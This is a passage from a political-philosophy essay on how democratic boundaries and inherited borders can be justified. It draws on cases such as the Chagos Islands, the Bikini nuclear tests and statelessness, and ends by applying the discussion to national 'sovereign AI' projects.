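A further limit matters more for deciding who belongs to the demos. The drought gives the intruders a right to drink, but not to run the water hole or outvote the neighbours on how to use it. As with the settlers on the seized island, a reason to let people stay does not by itself justify keeping their government. Everyone who lives there will need common rules, but the example does not show who should make them.

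### Claims that did not fade

Indigenous peoples often want authority over a place as well as the use of it, and their attachment has sometimes lasted much longer than one might expect from Waldron's argument. The United States took the Black Hills of South Dakota from the Sioux in 1877, and in 1980 its Supreme Court upheld compensation of about $106 million. The Sioux have refused the money ever since because they want the hills, and with interest it has grown to well over a billion dollars.

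The worry about waiting also has a real precedent. From 1795 New York State bought most of the Oneida people's land without the approval that federal law required. Two centuries later the Oneida bought some of it back on the open market and claimed the right to govern it themselves, free of local taxes. In *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled against them, eight to one. The judges relied on how long the Oneida had waited and on the expectations of the area's residents, almost none of whom were Oneida. Yet federal courts had refused to hear such claims until 1974, so they were partly to blame for the delay that benefited New York.

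In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a large part of eastern Oklahoma was still a reservation of the Muscogee (Creek) Nation for the purposes of criminal law, because Congress had promised the Nation the reservation and never abolished it. Oklahoma had acted for a century as if the reservation were gone. Justice Gorsuch wrote that unlawful acts, even when "performed long enough and with sufficient vigor", do not change the law.

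The area includes most of Tulsa. Residents kept their homes and their votes, though Oklahoma lost the power to prosecute many crimes involving Native Americans. The decision caused confusion in the courts, but it shows that a government can honour a very old claim without sending anyone away. Claimants may be asking to run their own courts, yet people often defend inherited borders as if the only alternative were mass expulsion.

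Jeff Spinner-Halev's *Enduring Injustice* (2012) argues that an old injustice should concern us most when it is still going on. This seems a sensible way to choose among claims, since nearly everyone has an ancestor who was robbed. Someone with Mercian ancestors lives as well as their neighbours and can vote as they do. By contrast, conquest weakened the governments of the Oneida and the Creek but did not destroy them, and those governments never stopped asking for their authority back.

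### The Chagos Islands

In 1965 Britain detached the Chagos Islands from its colony of Mauritius, more than 2,000 kilometres away, so that the United States could build a military base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, told the Mauritian leader that he could go home with independence or without it. Mauritian ministers then agreed in principle to the detachment, in return for £3 million and other promises. Between 1967 and 1973 Britain removed all of the roughly 1,500 to 2,000 inhabitants or stopped them from coming back. Most ended up poor in Mauritius or the Seychelles.

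Read literally, the Cairo pledge would have left the islands with Britain, since they were no longer part of Mauritius when it became independent in 1968. In a 2019 advisory opinion, however, the International Court of Justice found by thirteen votes to one that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius and had to give up the islands as rapidly as possible. The court held that by 1965 the people of a colony had a right to self-determination over the whole of its territory, so Britain could not remove part of it without their free and genuine consent. The ministers' agreement did not count as such consent because Britain still governed Mauritius.

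This closes a large loophole in uti possidetis. If the borders on the day of independence were final even when they had been changed the day before, a departing empire could keep any harbour or mine by redrawing the colony first. The judges were also stricter about consent than those in the temple case, who did not accept fear of France as an excuse for Siam's silence.

The advisory opinion was not binding, and Britain did not leave the Chagos Islands. In May 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 116 to 6 to demand that it withdraw within six months. Negotiations with Mauritius began in 2022. In May 2025 the two governments signed a treaty that recognises Mauritian sovereignty over the islands and lets Britain keep running Diego Garcia for 99 years, at an average cost of about £101 million a year. Mauritius may resettle the other islands, but not Diego Garcia. The treaty had not been ratified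 when, in January 2026, President Trump called it an act of "great stupidity", although his government had earlier welcomed it. The British government then postponed a debate on the bill to implement it.

Neither government gave the Chagossians a seat at the negotiations. Some Chagossians support Mauritius, while others want the islands to stay British or want a vote of their own. The judges had treated the right to decide as belonging to the people of Mauritius as a whole. They had a good legal reason, but it came from colonial administration, since Britain had governed the islands as part of the colony of Mauritius. In a vote across Mauritius, a few thousand Chagossians would have almost no influence on what happens to the islands that Britain removed them or their parents from.

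Britain can point to a 1982 settlement in which many islanders accepted money and signed or thumbprinted forms giving up any claim to return. The European Court of Human Rights relied on that settlement in 2012 when it declined to hear their case. Many of the islanders could not read the forms and say nobody explained them. In February 2026 a few Chagossians landed on Île du Coin, one of the outer islands, and said they had come to stay.

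## Boundaries that are arbitrary in origin but justified by what they do

Someone who wants to keep existing borders can accept all of this history and still argue that the borders should stay because of what they do now. This is probably the best defence of them, since no discovery about the past can refute it. But it is also harder to make, because she has to show that a border does something useful.

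### Why there are lines, and why they run where they do

Suppose a town has two primary schools, and the council sends children east of the railway to one and children west of it to the other. A father asks why his daughter cannot attend the school across the tracks. If he wants to know why there are catchment areas at all, the council can answer that staff at each school need to know how many children to expect, and that every child needs a school that has to take her. If he wants to know why the line follows the railway rather than the canal, the council may only be able to say that the line had to go somewhere.

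The town can have a good reason for having catchment areas even if neither that reason nor any other favours the railway as a boundary. In *The Law of Peoples*, an essay on the principles that should govern relations between peoples, Rawls (1993) makes much the same point about borders. He argues that a society's government has an important role within its boundaries, however arbitrary they look to a historian. In a note, he compares them with the borders between American states. Wyoming and Colorado meet along a line of latitude, but the arbitrariness of that line is not enough reason to abolish the states.

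Rawls explained the government's role by comparing territory with property. A field will probably go to ruin if nobody in particular is responsible for it or bears the loss. A people's territory has to support them for ever, so Rawls made the people themselves, organised under a government, responsible for the land, the environment and the size of the population. If they exhaust their land, they may not make up for it by conquering their neighbours or moving to another people's territory without permission.

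The history of the Aral Sea partly supports him. From the 1960s Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed it to irrigate cotton, and it shrank to a fraction of its size. One government controlled almost the whole basin, but the loss fell on fishing towns that could not vote out the planners in Moscow. After 1991 the shore belonged to Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, whose border Soviet officials had drawn for their own purposes. In 2005 Kazakhstan finished a dam that kept one river's water in the northern part of the sea, and the fish came back there. The dam also kept that water out of the southern part, which has mostly dried up. The border had no great merit in itself, but it gave Kazakhstan control of part of the sea and a reason to look after it, which Kazakhstan did only north of the dam.

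This argument requires somebody to be in charge of each territory, but not anyone in particular, so a conqueror who managed the forests well might satisfy it. Rawls acknowledged that violence produced many boundaries and that some peoples are wrongly subject to others, and he wanted a further part of his theory to deal with such cases. He also held that no people may claim independence if doing so means subjugating another. But he did not use any of this to question existing boundaries. *Critical Notice of John Rawls The Law of Peoples*, a review of the 1999 book that grew out of the essay, observes that he took peoples to coincide more or less with today's states. He distinguished the two mainly because he thought states, as traditionally understood, were driven by self-interest and power.

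Catchment areas are also easier to accept when both schools are good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Justice*, citizenship seems as morally arbitrary as race or gender, since nobody chooses where to be born, and the political theorist Joseph Carens finds something "almost feudal" in letting justice depend on it. Rawls thought richer societies must help poorer ones until they can run decent institutions, but he rejected any general principle for reducing inequality between societies, partly because he thought a country's political culture usually matters more than its natural resources. Even if he was right, a child in Niger did not choose Niger's political culture either. Niger should have a government because somebody needs to look after the country, but that doesn't explain why the child should get so much less schooling than a child in Norway.

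### The lifeguard and the swimmers

In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, the political theorist Goodin (1988) defends boundaries in a way that takes this inequality into account. He begins with the puzzle that most people assume we owe more to fellow citizens than to foreigners, yet in some ways states have to treat foreigners better. Britain may requisition a British ship in a Dutch port, but it may not requisition a Dutch ship in a British port except in an extreme emergency. A government may dam a river at the expense of its own citizens downstream, but not at the expense of foreigners across a border.

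One explanation is that a state is a club for mutual benefit, whose members accept burdens in return for advantages that outsiders don't get. Goodin rejects this because such a club would expel people with disabilities so severe that they will always cost more than they contribute. States don't do this, and few people think they should. Such a club would also give full membership to every guest worker who pays in more than he takes out, which many states don't do.

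Goodin thinks our duties to fellow citizens are really duties that everyone owes to everyone. Suppose hundreds of people on a beach see a swimmer in trouble. If they all rush in, they will get in each other's way and several may drown. It is better to appoint a lifeguard, who then has a special duty to do what anybody ought to do. Hospital patients likewise do better with one doctor each than with a few minutes from every doctor in the building. States divide up the work of protecting people in the same way, and citizenship assigns each person a protector.

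On Goodin's account, it hardly matters how anyone came to belong to a particular state. A lifeguard has to rescue a swimmer because somebody appointed her, whatever their reasons were. Goodin says that most people ended up with their states through historical accident and convention, and he accepts this as long as everyone has a state capable of looking after them.

Some people, however, have no state to look after them. If a clerical error leaves a hospital patient off every doctor's list, every doctor in the hospital is responsible for that patient. Goodin thinks all states are responsible for refugees and stateless people in the same way. A state may put its own citizens first only on the assumption that everyone else has a state doing the same for them. When some people have no such state, it is wrong to press the claims of one's own citizens strongly at their expense.

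Myanmar, for example, denies citizenship to most of its Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and in 2017 its army drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. If Goodin is right, Japan had as much responsibility for them as Bangladesh did. But Bangladesh, which is far poorer, has housed most of them because it is next door. Goodin admits that the duty to take in refugees falls on states as a group and not on any particular one, so each can wait for the others to act. No one can assign refugees to a state the way a hospital manager can assign the forgotten patient to somebody.

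Goodin also thinks that protectors need the means to do their work, so resources should move to states that have too few for the people they look after. States that cannot cope should get help, or others should reconstitute them. Murakami (2025) argues that readers tend to notice Goodin's idea of assigning responsibility and overlook its connection with vulnerability. That connection makes these conclusions less surprising, since people are given a protector because they are vulnerable without one. Goodin considers the present assignment so imperfect that it is often, "perhaps ordinarily", wrong to put compatriots first. Few defenders of borders would want to go that far, but if they accept his reason for having borders, it is hard for them to reject this conclusion without denying that so many people lack a capable protector.

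Some critics objected that, on this view, a poor country ought to volunteer to become a colony of a rich one. Goodin replied that this would follow only if its people had no strong interest in governing themselves and the colonial power really would look after them. This is a fair answer, but the interest in self-government does not come from his model, in which swimmers don't elect the lifeguard and patients don't vote on each other's treatment. The model explains why everyone needs a state to protect them, but not why they should have a share in running it.

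### Why political equals need a lasting electorate

Song starts from that share. In her view, political equality is part of what democracy is, and it requires that each person have a vote, freedom of speech and conscience, and a real chance to influence what their government does.

Securing these rights takes a legislature, courts and police, which in the modern world means a state. People need these institutions because they disagree about which rights they have and when someone has violated them, and because some would ignore other people's rights even if everyone agreed.

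Equal rights are not enough either, because people with more money, information and free time have more influence. Reducing that advantage requires some redistribution. Selfish voters may support insurance against misfortunes that could happen to them, but have little reason to pay for the housing of people who will always be poorer than they are. Supporting that takes *solidarity*, by which Song means that people give some weight to each other's interests, and not only as a means to their own. Solidarity also makes it easier to compromise, since someone who gives way today has to trust others to do so another time. Song thinks that states have become the main place where people trust each other like this, because the people in them have shared institutions for so long.

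Constantly changing electorates would undermine this trust. Whelan objected that the all-affected principle would require them, and Song thinks the all-subjected principle would too. In the town that wants to dam its river, the farmers downstream would vote on the dam, commuters on the new road, and another group on the hospital. People would have little reason to give way to others they might never vote with again, and representatives would not know from one month to the next whom they answer to. Song expects that most political argument would be about who should have a say, leaving less time to discuss decisions such as whether to build the dam.

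A world state would avoid this problem, since its electorate would always be the same. Song rejects it partly because each person's voice would count for so little among billions, and because a corrupt world government would have far more force than a corrupt national one. Her evidence about size is much less convincing than her case against shifting electorates. She cites studies that found the highest turnout in small countries such as Malta, but they also found that the main difference was between very small countries and all the others. This is a reason to prefer Malta to France, but it doesn't show that France is better than something larger. India has more than a sixth of the world's people and dozens of languages, and it has held competitive elections for most of its history since independence. Song concedes that large democracies like India also have trouble giving everyone an equal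 voice.

Miller also appeals to equality and solidarity. He explains that a lasting electorate matters for equality because people who lose a one-off vote usually have no effect on the result, but over many votes they can expect to win some. Suppose 60 per cent of voters win each time. If a different 60 per cent win on each issue, the average voter wins six times out of ten. If the same 60 per cent always win, four voters in ten never win anything, though their votes count equally.

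A stable electorate is therefore not enough, because its majorities also have to change. Miller thinks they usually will if people's interests overlap in many ways, and that this is most likely within existing states. He grants that these states have somewhat arbitrary shapes, but they are justified because the people inside can live together as political equals.

Where people can't, the same reasons support a change. Miller would consider letting part of a state secede, or merging two units if neither can decide much without seriously affecting the other. The town and the farmers, for example, could form a single district for the whole valley, or keep their separate councils and put only the river under a joint board. Either would give the farmers a say without creating a new electorate for every question.

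### Rival maps

Song shows that lasting electorates are better than ones that change from issue to issue, and most people who dispute a border already agree. In 1920, a government of six Irish counties, nine counties or the whole island could have run courts, paid pensions and held regular elections with a lasting electorate. Some of these governments would have treated their minorities worse than others, but Song's objection to shifting electorates doesn't apply to any of them.

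Song does not claim that it does. She denies favouring the status quo because it is the status quo, and accepts in a note that there may be good reasons to move a border, such as correcting a historical injustice or helping a minority that always loses. She argues for having territorial states, just as the council argues for having catchment areas.

One advantage of existing states is that they already have courts, tax records, political parties and some trust. How much this matters depends on what a new state would start with. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, both halves already had their own parliaments and governments. They gave up their common currency after about five weeks, and both joined the European Union eleven years later. Independence would be much harder for a region that has never governed itself, and the people who depend on its hospitals might suffer in the meantime.

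### Solidarity by force

States sometimes built solidarity through coercion. In 1794 the Abbé Grégoire, a priest and politician, reported to France's revolutionary assembly that at least six million French citizens knew no French and that only about three million spoke it well. Over the next century and a half, the government tried to change this. Some schoolteachers in Brittany punished children for speaking Breton by making them wear a wooden clog around the neck. Today most Bretons consider themselves French as well as Breton, and few want independence.

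If solidarity helps to justify the French state, then the state gets some credit for the results of humiliating children. It does seem that the attachment today's Bretons feel is their own, however it came about, and that breaking up France would do nothing for the children with the clogs. But if solidarity always counted, regardless of how a government produced it, any government could strengthen its claim to a region by suppressing the local language, and would have the same bad incentive as a government that sends settlers. To avoid this, a defender of existing borders should give a government no credit for unity that it is still imposing.

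Coercion doesn't reliably produce solidarity. Turkey banned publishing in Kurdish from 1983 to 1991, and a Kurdish insurgency that began in 1984 lasted about forty years. People who have lived under one government for a long time therefore don't necessarily feel solidarity.

Miller describes a disagreement about where solidarity comes from. Some theorists think almost any group can develop it by cooperating politically for long enough. Others think the group must already share an identity, such as a common culture. Neither view gives much support to keeping every border where it is. If cooperation is enough, people inside new borders could develop solidarity too, though it might take a generation or more. And many existing states never had the shared identity that the second view requires.

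### When a border stops working

If a state's borders deserve respect because of what the state does, they deserve less respect when the state stops doing it. Song's argument does not support a dictatorship, because a dictatorship denies people an equal say. Goodin's argument supports a state only as far as it protects the people in its charge. Rawls holds that independence does not protect a government that violates human rights from condemnation or, in grave cases, intervention.

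But a bad government does not always mean a bad border. In April 1974 army officers overthrew a dictatorship that had ruled Portugal for more than forty years. The border with Spain did not need to move, because the people inside it could govern themselves well enough once they had free elections. The dictatorship had also treated Angola and Mozambique as provinces of Portugal. Their independence movements objected to belonging to Portugal at all, so free elections in Lisbon could not have satisfied them, and both countries left in 1975. A border can stay if a better government would solve the problem, but otherwise usefulness is no longer a reason to keep it.

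Somalia is a harder case. Its central government collapsed in 1991, and the north declared independence as Somaliland. It claimed the borders of a former British colony that had been a separate state for five days in 1960. Somaliland has since run its own police, courts and currency. The runner-up in its 2003 presidential election lost by fewer than 300 votes out of nearly half a million and accepted the result. Yet no UN member recognised Somaliland until Israel did in December 2025.

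Other governments had worried that recognition would encourage separatists elsewhere in Africa. That may be a good reason to leave Somalia's border alone, but it concerns possible effects in other countries. The border can't be justified by what Somalia's government does in the north, because that government has done almost nothing there since 1991.

Somaliland has to meet the same standard. Many people in Las Anod, a town in the east of the territory Somaliland claims, never accepted its rule and wanted to remain part of Somalia. In 2023 Somaliland's army shelled the town for months before local fighters drove it out. If Somaliland has earned its independence by governing well, it has no such claim to Las Anod.

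## Conditions that made arbitrary boundaries tolerable to outsiders

A lasting electorate mainly benefits its members. The farmers downstream are affected by the town's dam but get no pensions or courts from the town. If they are to accept the boundary too, they need some reason to tolerate having no vote in the town.

Most people accept having no vote in other countries most of the time. A Portuguese teacher cannot vote in Danish general elections and doesn't feel wronged. She might say that hardly anything the Danish parliament decides affects her, and that she has Portugal to look after her. Denmark lacks the power to give Portugal orders. If the Danes did something foolish, they could reverse it after the next election. She could also move to Denmark, where she could vote in local elections. And if the Danish police arrested her on holiday, they would have to respect the laws and treaties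 that protect foreigners.

Each of her answers points to a condition that makes it easier to accept being left out. No single author sets out all six. The list draws on points that different writers made for different purposes, and someone else might divide it differently. The conditions affect whether an outsider could reasonably live with a boundary, but meeting them would not make the boundary just.

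### Decisions mostly bind the people inside

The British political theorist David Held examined this condition in *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995), arguing that theorists of democracy had taken two things for granted: that voters can remove the people who govern them, and that the government's decisions fall on those same voters. Good elections secure the first, but the second can still fail. Goldblatt explains in *At the Limits of Political Possibility* that Held challenged liberal democracy on its own terms because he thought its premises called for something more radical. If rulers ought to answer to the people they affect, it is hard to see why this should stop at the border.

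The second match is never perfect. If it were, the all-affected principle would give the vote to exactly the people who already have it, and outsiders would have no complaint. One of Held's examples was interest rates. Around 1980 the US central bank raised its rates to nearly 20 per cent to bring down American inflation. Mexico had borrowed heavily in dollars, and in August 1982 it announced that it could not pay.

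Climate change is a much larger failure, because carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever people emit it. The people of Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, have done very little to cause it and cannot vote in any of the countries that have done most. After a campaign by Pacific law students, Vanuatu persuaded the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion on what states owe one another. The International Court of Justice delivered it on 23 July 2025. It was only the court's fifth unanimous advisory opinion, according to the American Society of International Law.

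The judges started from an existing duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) explains that they held this duty extends beyond direct cross-border harm and covers the climate. States must take a high degree of care because the risk is beyond dispute, and must cooperate because separate efforts may not achieve much. The duty binds even states outside the climate treaties. A government can break it by subsidising fossil fuels, licensing exploration for them or failing to regulate private companies. Stop Ecocide International's *International Court of Justice Sets Out States’ Climate Obligations* quotes the consequences, which include stopping the wrongful conduct and making "full reparation to injured States".

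The opinion is not binding, and the judges did not say which states had broken the law. They left the electorates as they were, so people in Vanuatu still have no vote in US elections, but they limited what each electorate may do to people outside it.

### Nearly everyone has a state of their own

People outside one state usually belong to another, and Goodin's idea that states divide up the work of protecting people depends on this. Their own government can also speak for them abroad. Vanuatu's government could ask the General Assembly for something, which a village there could not have done, since only states are members.

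UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, counted about 4.7 million people without a nationality at the end of June 2026 (*Figures at a glance*). The true number is probably much higher. Only 100 countries supplied data for the agency's count of 4.5 million at the end of 2025, and some countries with known stateless populations did not, according to *Global Trends* (2026). The Rohingya made up 41 per cent of the 2025 count. Most of the others have never had to flee. Côte d'Ivoire has 931,000 stateless people, and Thailand has around 610,000.

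About 46,100 people gained a nationality or had one confirmed in 2025. At that rate it would take about a century to reach everyone counted as stateless, even if nobody else became stateless. The pace then slowed to 10,500 people in the first half of 2026, according to UNHCR's *Mid-Year Trends*. Governments can do much better when they try, as North Macedonia did in 2025 when it settled the last known cases left over from the break-up of Yugoslavia.

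Rising seas could deprive people of a state by covering the land it governs. The International Court of Justice said in 2025 that a state does not necessarily cease to exist when it loses one of its constituent elements. The citizens of a submerged low-lying island country might therefore keep their passports and a seat at the UN, but they would have no schools or hospitals unless another country gave them somewhere to build them.

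### No state can dominate all the others

The Swiss lawyer Emer de Vattel, in *The Law of Nations* (1758), described the balance of power as an arrangement in which no state can dictate to the others. A Portuguese teacher can ignore Danish elections partly because no Danish government could force Portugal to do anything. If one could, she would depend on the goodwill of Danish voters, which would be uncomfortable even while they were kind.

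But a balance among strong states does not protect weak ones. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each took a piece of Poland, so that none of them would gain too much over the others, and by 1795 they had taken all of it. Vattel's condition that no state dominate Europe was met while this happened.

Overseas empires also grew while the European powers kept one another in check. In September 1939 the viceroy of India, who answered to the government in London, declared India at war without consulting Indian politicians, and about two and a half million Indians went on to serve in the war. Unlike British voters, Indians could not vote out the government that had taken them to war.

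An outsider therefore needs a world in which no state or group of states can dominate *hers*. This condition is much more demanding, and today's world only partly meets it. The Indian Express' *US, Russia vote against climate resolution on greenhouse emissions at UN* reports that the Trump administration urged other governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw a resolution supporting the climate opinion. Vanuatu went ahead, and the General Assembly adopted the resolution on 20 May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions (allAfrica, 2026). A small state could defy a very large one on this occasion, but the resolution could not force the United States to burn less oil.

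### Decisions and borders can later be changed

People tolerate a bad decision more easily if they expect to reverse it. Näsström thinks people excluded from a demos can keep making new claims, and Miller thinks people have often redrawn boundaries for the better. Both views give outsiders some reason to be patient, but patience makes sense only if a later decision can undo the damage of an earlier one.

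The United States captured the Marshall Islands, a group of Pacific atolls, from Japan in the Second World War. In March 1946 it moved the 167 inhabitants off Bikini Atoll to test atomic bombs there, after asking them to leave temporarily for "the good of mankind". *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (2024), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), describes what happened to them. They reportedly starved on the first atoll they went to, and in 1948 they ended up on Kili, a small island with no lagoon to fish in. In 1968 American officials announced that Bikini was habitable again. Some families went back, but scientists found rising levels of radioactive caesium in their bodies, and in 1978 they had to leave again.

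The political decisions behind this were fairly easy to reverse. The tests in the islands stopped in 1958, and American trusteeship ended in 1986, when the Marshall Islands became a state in free association with the United States, but the Bikinians still have not gone home. The fallout included plutonium-239, which takes 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity, although the US Department of Energy puts present doses in the islands below the international safety standard.

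The financial settlement has been harder to change. In 1986 the Marshallese government gave up all claims arising from the nuclear tests, "past, present and future", under an agreement that set up a $150 million fund. A tribunal later assessed the damage at more than $2.3 billion, and no claimant has received the full amount. The United States says it has given the affected communities about $850 million in total. The agreement let the Marshall Islands ask for more if new injuries came to light, and its government did so in 2000. The US State Department found that the request did not meet the criteria, and Congress has not acted on it. RNZ's *Marshall Islands nuclear legacy* (2025) reports that too few health studies exist to give a clear picture of the harm, so nobody can say how large a fair sum would be.

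### People can leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared complaining and leaving as responses to an organisation that is getting worse. An outsider has no formal voice in another state, but she is better off if she can move there and eventually gain one, or escape a government that treats her badly. The possibility of leaving also puts some pressure on governments, because people who leave take their skills and taxes with them.

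The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 gives everyone a right to leave any country but to enter only their own. Leaving therefore depends on finding a country that will let you in. In May 1939 more than 900 passengers, nearly all Jewish refugees, sailed from Hamburg to Havana on the *St. Louis*. Cuba admitted fewer than thirty, and the United States and Canada refused the rest. The ship went back to Europe, where about 250 passengers later died in the Holocaust.

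Today, 65 per cent of refugees live in a country next to their own. Moving further is much harder than crossing that first border. UNHCR estimated that 2.9 million refugees needed resettlement in 2025, but only 81,800 reached a new country through resettlement or private sponsorship. That was less than half as many as the year before and under 3 per cent of those in need.

Even an open border does little for people who want to stay where they are. Having to leave was a large part of the harm done to the Bikinians.

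### Law limits what a state may do to foreigners

Immanuel Kant argued in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a country should not treat a stranger as an enemy merely because he has arrived there, and may turn him away only if this will not destroy him. The governments that refused the *St. Louis* did not meet even this minimal condition.

Later law also protected foreigners who stayed in their own country. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, Canada, damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The farmers had no vote in Canada, but the US government took up their complaint, and the two countries sent it to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. It also limited what the smelter could emit. The ruling established an early version of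 the duty that the judges extended to the climate in 2025. The farmers below the dam might well be content with a similar rule for their river.

The Marshallese also had legal protection, because the United States took on a duty to protect their rights and health when it became their trustee in 1947. On 1 March 1954 it exploded Bravo, the largest hydrogen bomb it ever tested, at Bikini. Fallout drifted over inhabited atolls, where children played in it as if it were snow. American officials took two or three days to evacuate Rongelap. They left the people of Ailuk where they were because they thought the risk was too small to justify the effort of moving them.

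That May the Marshallese petitioned the UN's Trusteeship Council to stop the tests, and the United States exploded another bomb the following week. The US representative told the council that everyone exposed had recovered, and the council only recommended precautions. A second petition, in 1956, drew a similar response, and 49 more tests followed. OHCHR also quotes an American remark of 1957 that sending the Rongelapese home would "afford most valuable ecological radiation data on human beings".

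The United States also exposed its own voters to fallout, by testing smaller bombs upwind of them in Nevada. The Bravo test in the Marshall Islands was about two hundred times as powerful as the largest above-ground test in Nevada. When farmers in Washington State complained about Canada, the United States backed them, but the Marshallese had to take their complaint about the United States to a council on which it sat.

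### Which conditions can replace others

An outsider may not need all six conditions, because some of them serve similar purposes. When a country's decisions harm people across its border, law can often make up for the harm. The arbitration probably did more for the farmers of Washington State than votes in Canada would have, because there were far too few of them to win a Canadian election. People who suffer serious harm from a large neighbour may therefore do better with an enforceable right than with a vote there.

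Having a good state can likewise make up for closed borders elsewhere. Few Norwegians would suffer much if they could not emigrate, though some would mind. Being free to leave makes up less well for having no state. A stateless person who can leave still needs another state to take her in and make her a citizen, so leaving can help her acquire a state but cannot replace having one.

Governments can sometimes bring claims on behalf of people who are not their own citizens. In 2019 the Gambia, a small West African country, took Myanmar to the International Court of Justice over its treatment of the Rohingya, who had no state to do it for them. Myanmar objected that the Gambia had suffered no injury. The judges let the case go ahead in 2022 because every party to the Genocide Convention has an interest in seeing the others obey it. Lawyers call a duty of this kind, owed to everyone, *erga omnes*.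 Jackson and Paddeu (2026), in *Erga omnes and erga omnes partes obligations*, consider it significant that the climate opinion recognises some climate duties as owed in this way. This means other countries may be able to bring a claim when the country harmed is too poor or too frightened to do so.

Protection from domination is much harder to replace, because several of the other conditions depend on it. A state strong enough to ignore an international ruling may do so when obeying would seriously harm its interests, although powerful states obey much of international law, often because they want others to obey it too. A government threatened by a stronger neighbour will also be less able to speak for its citizens when they need it to.

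When a decision causes permanent harm, nothing really substitutes for being able to undo it. Money can help the Bikinians, and they should have more, but no sum will clean the atoll. Law can help only if it applies before the harm is done. Outsiders therefore have a stronger claim to be heard before a foreign government explodes a hydrogen bomb than before it raises a tariff, which it can lower the next year.

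### Whether the conditions ever held

A critic can object that the six conditions never all held at once, so by this standard inherited boundaries were never tolerable. Before 1914 millions of Europeans crossed the Atlantic with few formalities, but much of Asia and nearly all of Africa was under foreign rule, and the United States had been turning away Chinese labourers since 1882. After 1945 the empires broke up, but moving to a rich country became harder. Meanwhile the nuclear powers tested bombs in the Pacific, and factories around the world warmed the planet.

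Tolerability comes in degrees and differs from one outsider to another, so that conclusion does not follow. In 1954 the same system of states was easy to live with for a Swede and terrible for a child on Rongelap. Tolerability can also improve. In 1945 some 750 million people, almost a third of humanity, lived in dependent territories, and fewer than two million do now.

Treaties also helped. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments have phased out almost all of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. Damage to the ozone layer was a global harm much like climate change, though far cheaper to stop.

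The courts' record is more mixed. American judges dismissed the Marshallese claims because the 1986 agreement had removed the courts' jurisdiction. Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) mentions a ruling that cited the climate opinion and found that the Dutch government had done too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Caribbean island. But Bonaire is part of the Netherlands, and its Dutch citizens can vote in Dutch elections, so the ruling helped a small group of insiders. A claim by people in Vanuatu would be a better test. Diplomats have done even less with the opinion. The Indian Express reports that at the 2025 climate talks in Belém, Saudi Arabia opposed any reference to it in the final texts and called the matter a "red, red line".

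The critic can fairly add that most of these repairs came late, and that the people who had suffered most often gained least. The system is not tolerable for a Rohingya woman in a camp in Bangladesh just because it works for the Portuguese. But she lacks citizenship and protection, and Myanmar could give her both without moving its border or letting foreigners vote. Many of the other failures likewise give outsiders strong claims against particular governments, and only sometimes a claim to join another demos or to redraw one.

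If tolerability comes in degrees, an arbitrary boundary can become less tolerable to outsiders. As a state's decisions do more and more permanent harm to people abroad who have no means of resisting, the state becomes less able to justify denying them a say, even if its borders have not changed.

| Condition | What it offers an outsider | A known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions mostly bind the people inside | Little to complain about | Climate change: Vanuatu has no vote in the countries that emit most |
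| Nearly everyone has a state of their own | Protection, and a government to speak for her | About 4.7 million stateless people in mid-2026 |
| No state can dominate all the others | Some power to refuse | Empire: the viceroy took India to war in 1939 without consulting Indian politicians |
| Decisions and borders can later be changed | A reason for patience | Bikini: the tests ended in 1958, but the islanders have not gone home |
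| People can leave | A way out, and perhaps a vote elsewhere | Closed borders: 81,800 refugees resettled or sponsored in 2025, out of 2.9 million in need |
| Law limits what a state may do to foreigners | Protection without a vote | The Marshallese petitions of 1954 and 1956 did not stop the tests |

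## What national AI projects take from the state system

People use the words "national" and "sovereign" for two different sorts of AI policy. A Portuguese teacher who does not mind having no vote in Denmark probably would not mind if the Danes built a chatbot to answer questions about Danish pensions. She might mind if a foreign government barred her from one of the best AI models in the world because of her passport.

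Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, and so to keep control over them. He complains that governments also use the term for projects that give them little control, such as "national" systems built on models that foreigners control. Companies use it too. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, describe a market in which firms sell governments "sovereign" data centres, cloud services and language models. One therefore has to look at each project to see who controls it and whom it serves. At least four different things go by the name:

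- A government or a domestic company builds a model that works well in the country's language and public offices. The boundary is mainly language, or residence when public services use the model.
- Developers write a country's values into a model's rules. The boundary is usually citizenship, or whoever the drafters take the nation to be.
- A government decides by nationality who may use a model. The boundary is citizenship.
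- A government directs the building of the most capable systems. The boundary is mainly territory, since the government relies on land, electricity and companies that its laws can reach.

Miller's distinction between domain and constituency is also useful for describing AI systems. The people who use a system need not be the people who decide its rules, and the system can affect people who do neither. A Danish model might answer anyone who writes to it in Danish, follow rules that a committee in Copenhagen drew up, and help an official decide whether an engineer in Bangalore gets a visa.

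### Speakers, residents and citizens

The border drawn after the 1920 vote in Schleswig left some Danish speakers in Germany. About 50,000 people in Germany still belong to the Danish minority, which runs its own schools. A good Danish-language model would be more useful to a pupil in one of those schools, who is probably a German citizen, than to many Greenlanders, who are Danish citizens but grew up speaking Greenlandic.

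This mismatch between speakers and citizens does little harm, because the pupil benefits at no Dane's expense. The mismatch is extreme for SEA-LION, a family of models from Singapore. Yew and colleagues note that supporters praise how well the models handle Indonesian languages, and Indonesia has more than forty times as many people as Singapore.

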